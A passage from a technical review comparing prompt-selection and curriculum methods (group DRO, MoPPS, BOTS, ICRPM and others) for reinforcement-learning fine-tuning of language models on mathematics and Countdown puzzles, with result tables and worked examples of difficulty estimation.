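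### Higher averages, and one small test of the worst group

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems and tested each method separately. The table gives pass@8 in per cent on their benchmarks, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Parameters | GRPO | Reweighting prompts | Allocating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 (+9.74%) | 56.1 (+10.64%) |
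| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 (+13.13%) | 62.3 (+10.59%) |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 (+8.96%) | 67.8 (+9.20%) |

Reweighting added 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Average accuracy on single answers also rose on every benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.4% to 16.0%, about one more problem out of 60.

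The table shows each run's best checkpoint without error bars, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Comparing the adversary with a fixed extra weight on groups 6 to 8 would show whether the adversary needs to adapt.

None of these figures measures worst-group performance, which Panaganti and colleagues measured only in what they call a toy study of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, a set of competition problems. The worst group's success rate on single answers was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO, and 39.6% with their version. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the worst group also improved in the main experiments.

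### Aiming for a success rate of one half

Other methods target prompts of medium difficulty. The simplest is dynamic sampling, which generates answers for a large pool of prompts and discards the prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. Like measured tail selection, this wastes a lot of computation. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the waste by first generating four to eight answers per prompt, then generating the rest only if the prompt's difficulty is suitable.

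Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, replaced this screening with a running estimate for each prompt. Their method, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), represents what it has learned about a prompt's success rate as a Beta distribution. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which act as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is a/(a + b). Both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally likely. After k new answers, of which s are correct, the update is

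a ← λa + (1 − λ) + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ) + k − s

The discount λ determines how much of the old evidence remains. This matters because the model keeps changing.

With λ = 0.5 and eight answers per visit, if two answers are correct on the first visit, the counts become 3 and 7, with a mean of 0.30. If six are correct on the next visit, the counts become 8 and 6, with a mean of 0.57. Without discounting, they would be 9 and 9, with a mean of 0.50, which gives too much weight to answers from the first visit, when the model was weaker.

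To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random success rate from each candidate prompt's distribution and takes the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. An untried prompt has a 20% chance of a draw between 0.4 and 0.6, so new prompts regularly enter the batch. Qu and colleagues also tried targets of 0.3 and 0.7 on arithmetic puzzles. Both did worse, because the lower target selected more prompts that the model never solved and the higher one selected more that it always solved.

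The table compares final accuracy in per cent. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

| Test and model size | Uniform sampling | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion (mean of five tests) | 48.6 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion (mean of five tests) | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| Countdown, three or four numbers, 3 billion | 69.9 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
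| Countdown, four numbers, 3 billion | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Geometry with diagrams, 3 billion | 40.7 | 44.3 | 45.2 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling in mathematics and Countdown, although dynamic sampling generated four to five times as many answers. In mathematics, MoPPS outperformed uniform sampling partly because training with uniform sampling was unstable and performance collapsed.

The estimates can become outdated, because MoPPS updates a prompt's counts only when that prompt is in the batch. If all eight answers fail on the first visit, the counts become 1 and 9, and only 1% of later draws exceed 0.4. MoPPS will then rarely select the prompt again, even if the model learns to solve it. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes a predictor that shares information between prompts.

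Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, update the estimates for untried prompts too. They need the success rates of a weak and a strong reference model on every prompt. Suppose that, on the latest batch, the weak model solves 20%, the strong one 60% and the model in training 50%. The model in training is then three quarters of the way from weak to strong. On an untried prompt that the weak model solves 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, BOTS predicts a success rate of

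0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%

It adds this prediction to the prompt's Beta distribution as if it came from real answers, but usually gives it less weight. Like MoPPS, it then draws a random value from each prompt's distribution and chooses prompts whose values are near one half. Shen and colleagues found that the reference models' predictions were most useful early in training, when few prompts had results of their own, and became less reliable later.

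Prompt Curriculum Learning, which Gao, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, also looks for prompts of medium difficulty. It trains a predictive model on the latest results, so its predictions are one update behind, as they are in MPTS.

These methods set aside prompts that the model always fails and return to them only if the model's estimated success rate on them rises, so none of the methods minimises worst-case or tail risk. Setting these prompts aside also limits training on prompts with wrong answer keys, and doesn't require estimating regret.

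### The Countdown comparison

Wen and colleagues, in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, also used their look-ahead predictor, ICRPM, to choose prompts. They aimed for a predicted success rate near one half, whereas for robots they aimed for the highest predicted risk. The rewards help explain the difference. A robot that misses its target speed still gets a higher return for coming closer, so it can learn from a hard task, but GRPO can't learn from a set of equally wrong answers because they all get the same reward.

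They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 updates on 20,000 Countdown problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer.

| Method | Three or four numbers | Four numbers (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Uniform sampling | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Prompt Curriculum Learning | 72.8 | 51.0 |
| MoPPS | 73.9 | 52.9 |
| GRESO | 73.8 | 53.8 |
| ICRPM | 75.1 | 55.7 |

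Training itself accounts for most of the improvement. On the harder test, ICRPM scored 4.6 points higher than uniform sampling and 2.8 higher than MoPPS, but on the ordinary test it led each by little more than a point. GRESO, another method of selecting prompts, came second on the harder test, but training with it took about 60% longer than with the others.

Wen and colleagues give no error bars for these results. MoPPS's gain over uniform sampling on the harder test was only 1.8 points here, compared with 5.9 and 7.6 points in its developers' tests with other models. Differences of one or two points in the table are therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods.

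The reward also gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. An unsolved prompt can therefore train the model to format its answers, with a training signal as strong as that from a single correct solution.

### New prompts and new kinds of problem

Most of these tests use new prompts of a familiar kind. In the Countdown experiments, the ordinary test uses new problems like those in training. The harder test always gives the model four numbers, as some training problems do, so it is closer to a reweighted training distribution than to a new kind of task. In both studies, selection produced larger gains on the harder test. Targeting medium difficulty can therefore prepare a model for a harder mix of familiar problems, even though it avoids the hardest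 prompts in training.

The geometry test also contains new problems from the same collection. In mathematics, Qu and colleagues trained on one set of competition problems and tested on others, some much harder. They also report an "out-of-distribution" test, which changes only the maximum answer length, from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. MoPPS kept a 2.2-point lead over uniform sampling on this test.

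Panaganti and colleagues also tested mostly on new mathematics problems, except for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reweighting raised GPQA accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points and allocating answers raised it by 1.1 to 3.0 points, which suggests the benefit extends somewhat beyond mathematics. They leave a systematic study of distribution shift to future work.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested models on deductive reasoning problems outside the training distribution. Training from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over uniform sampling with either GRPO or fine-tuning on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy if the model had some initial ability, whatever the order of the problems.

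The best order may also depend on the subject. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared three schedules on three types of problem. Easy-to-hard training did best on Sudoku, with 20.5% accuracy against 16.4% for random order. Random order did best on programming, with 60.7% against 58.0%. A mixed schedule did best on synthetic mathematics problems, with 39.0% against about 35% for the other two. These schedules used difficulty measures chosen in advance, such as the number of blank cells in a Sudoku, so the results do not show how a sampler that keeps re-estimating difficulty would perform on a new kind of problem.
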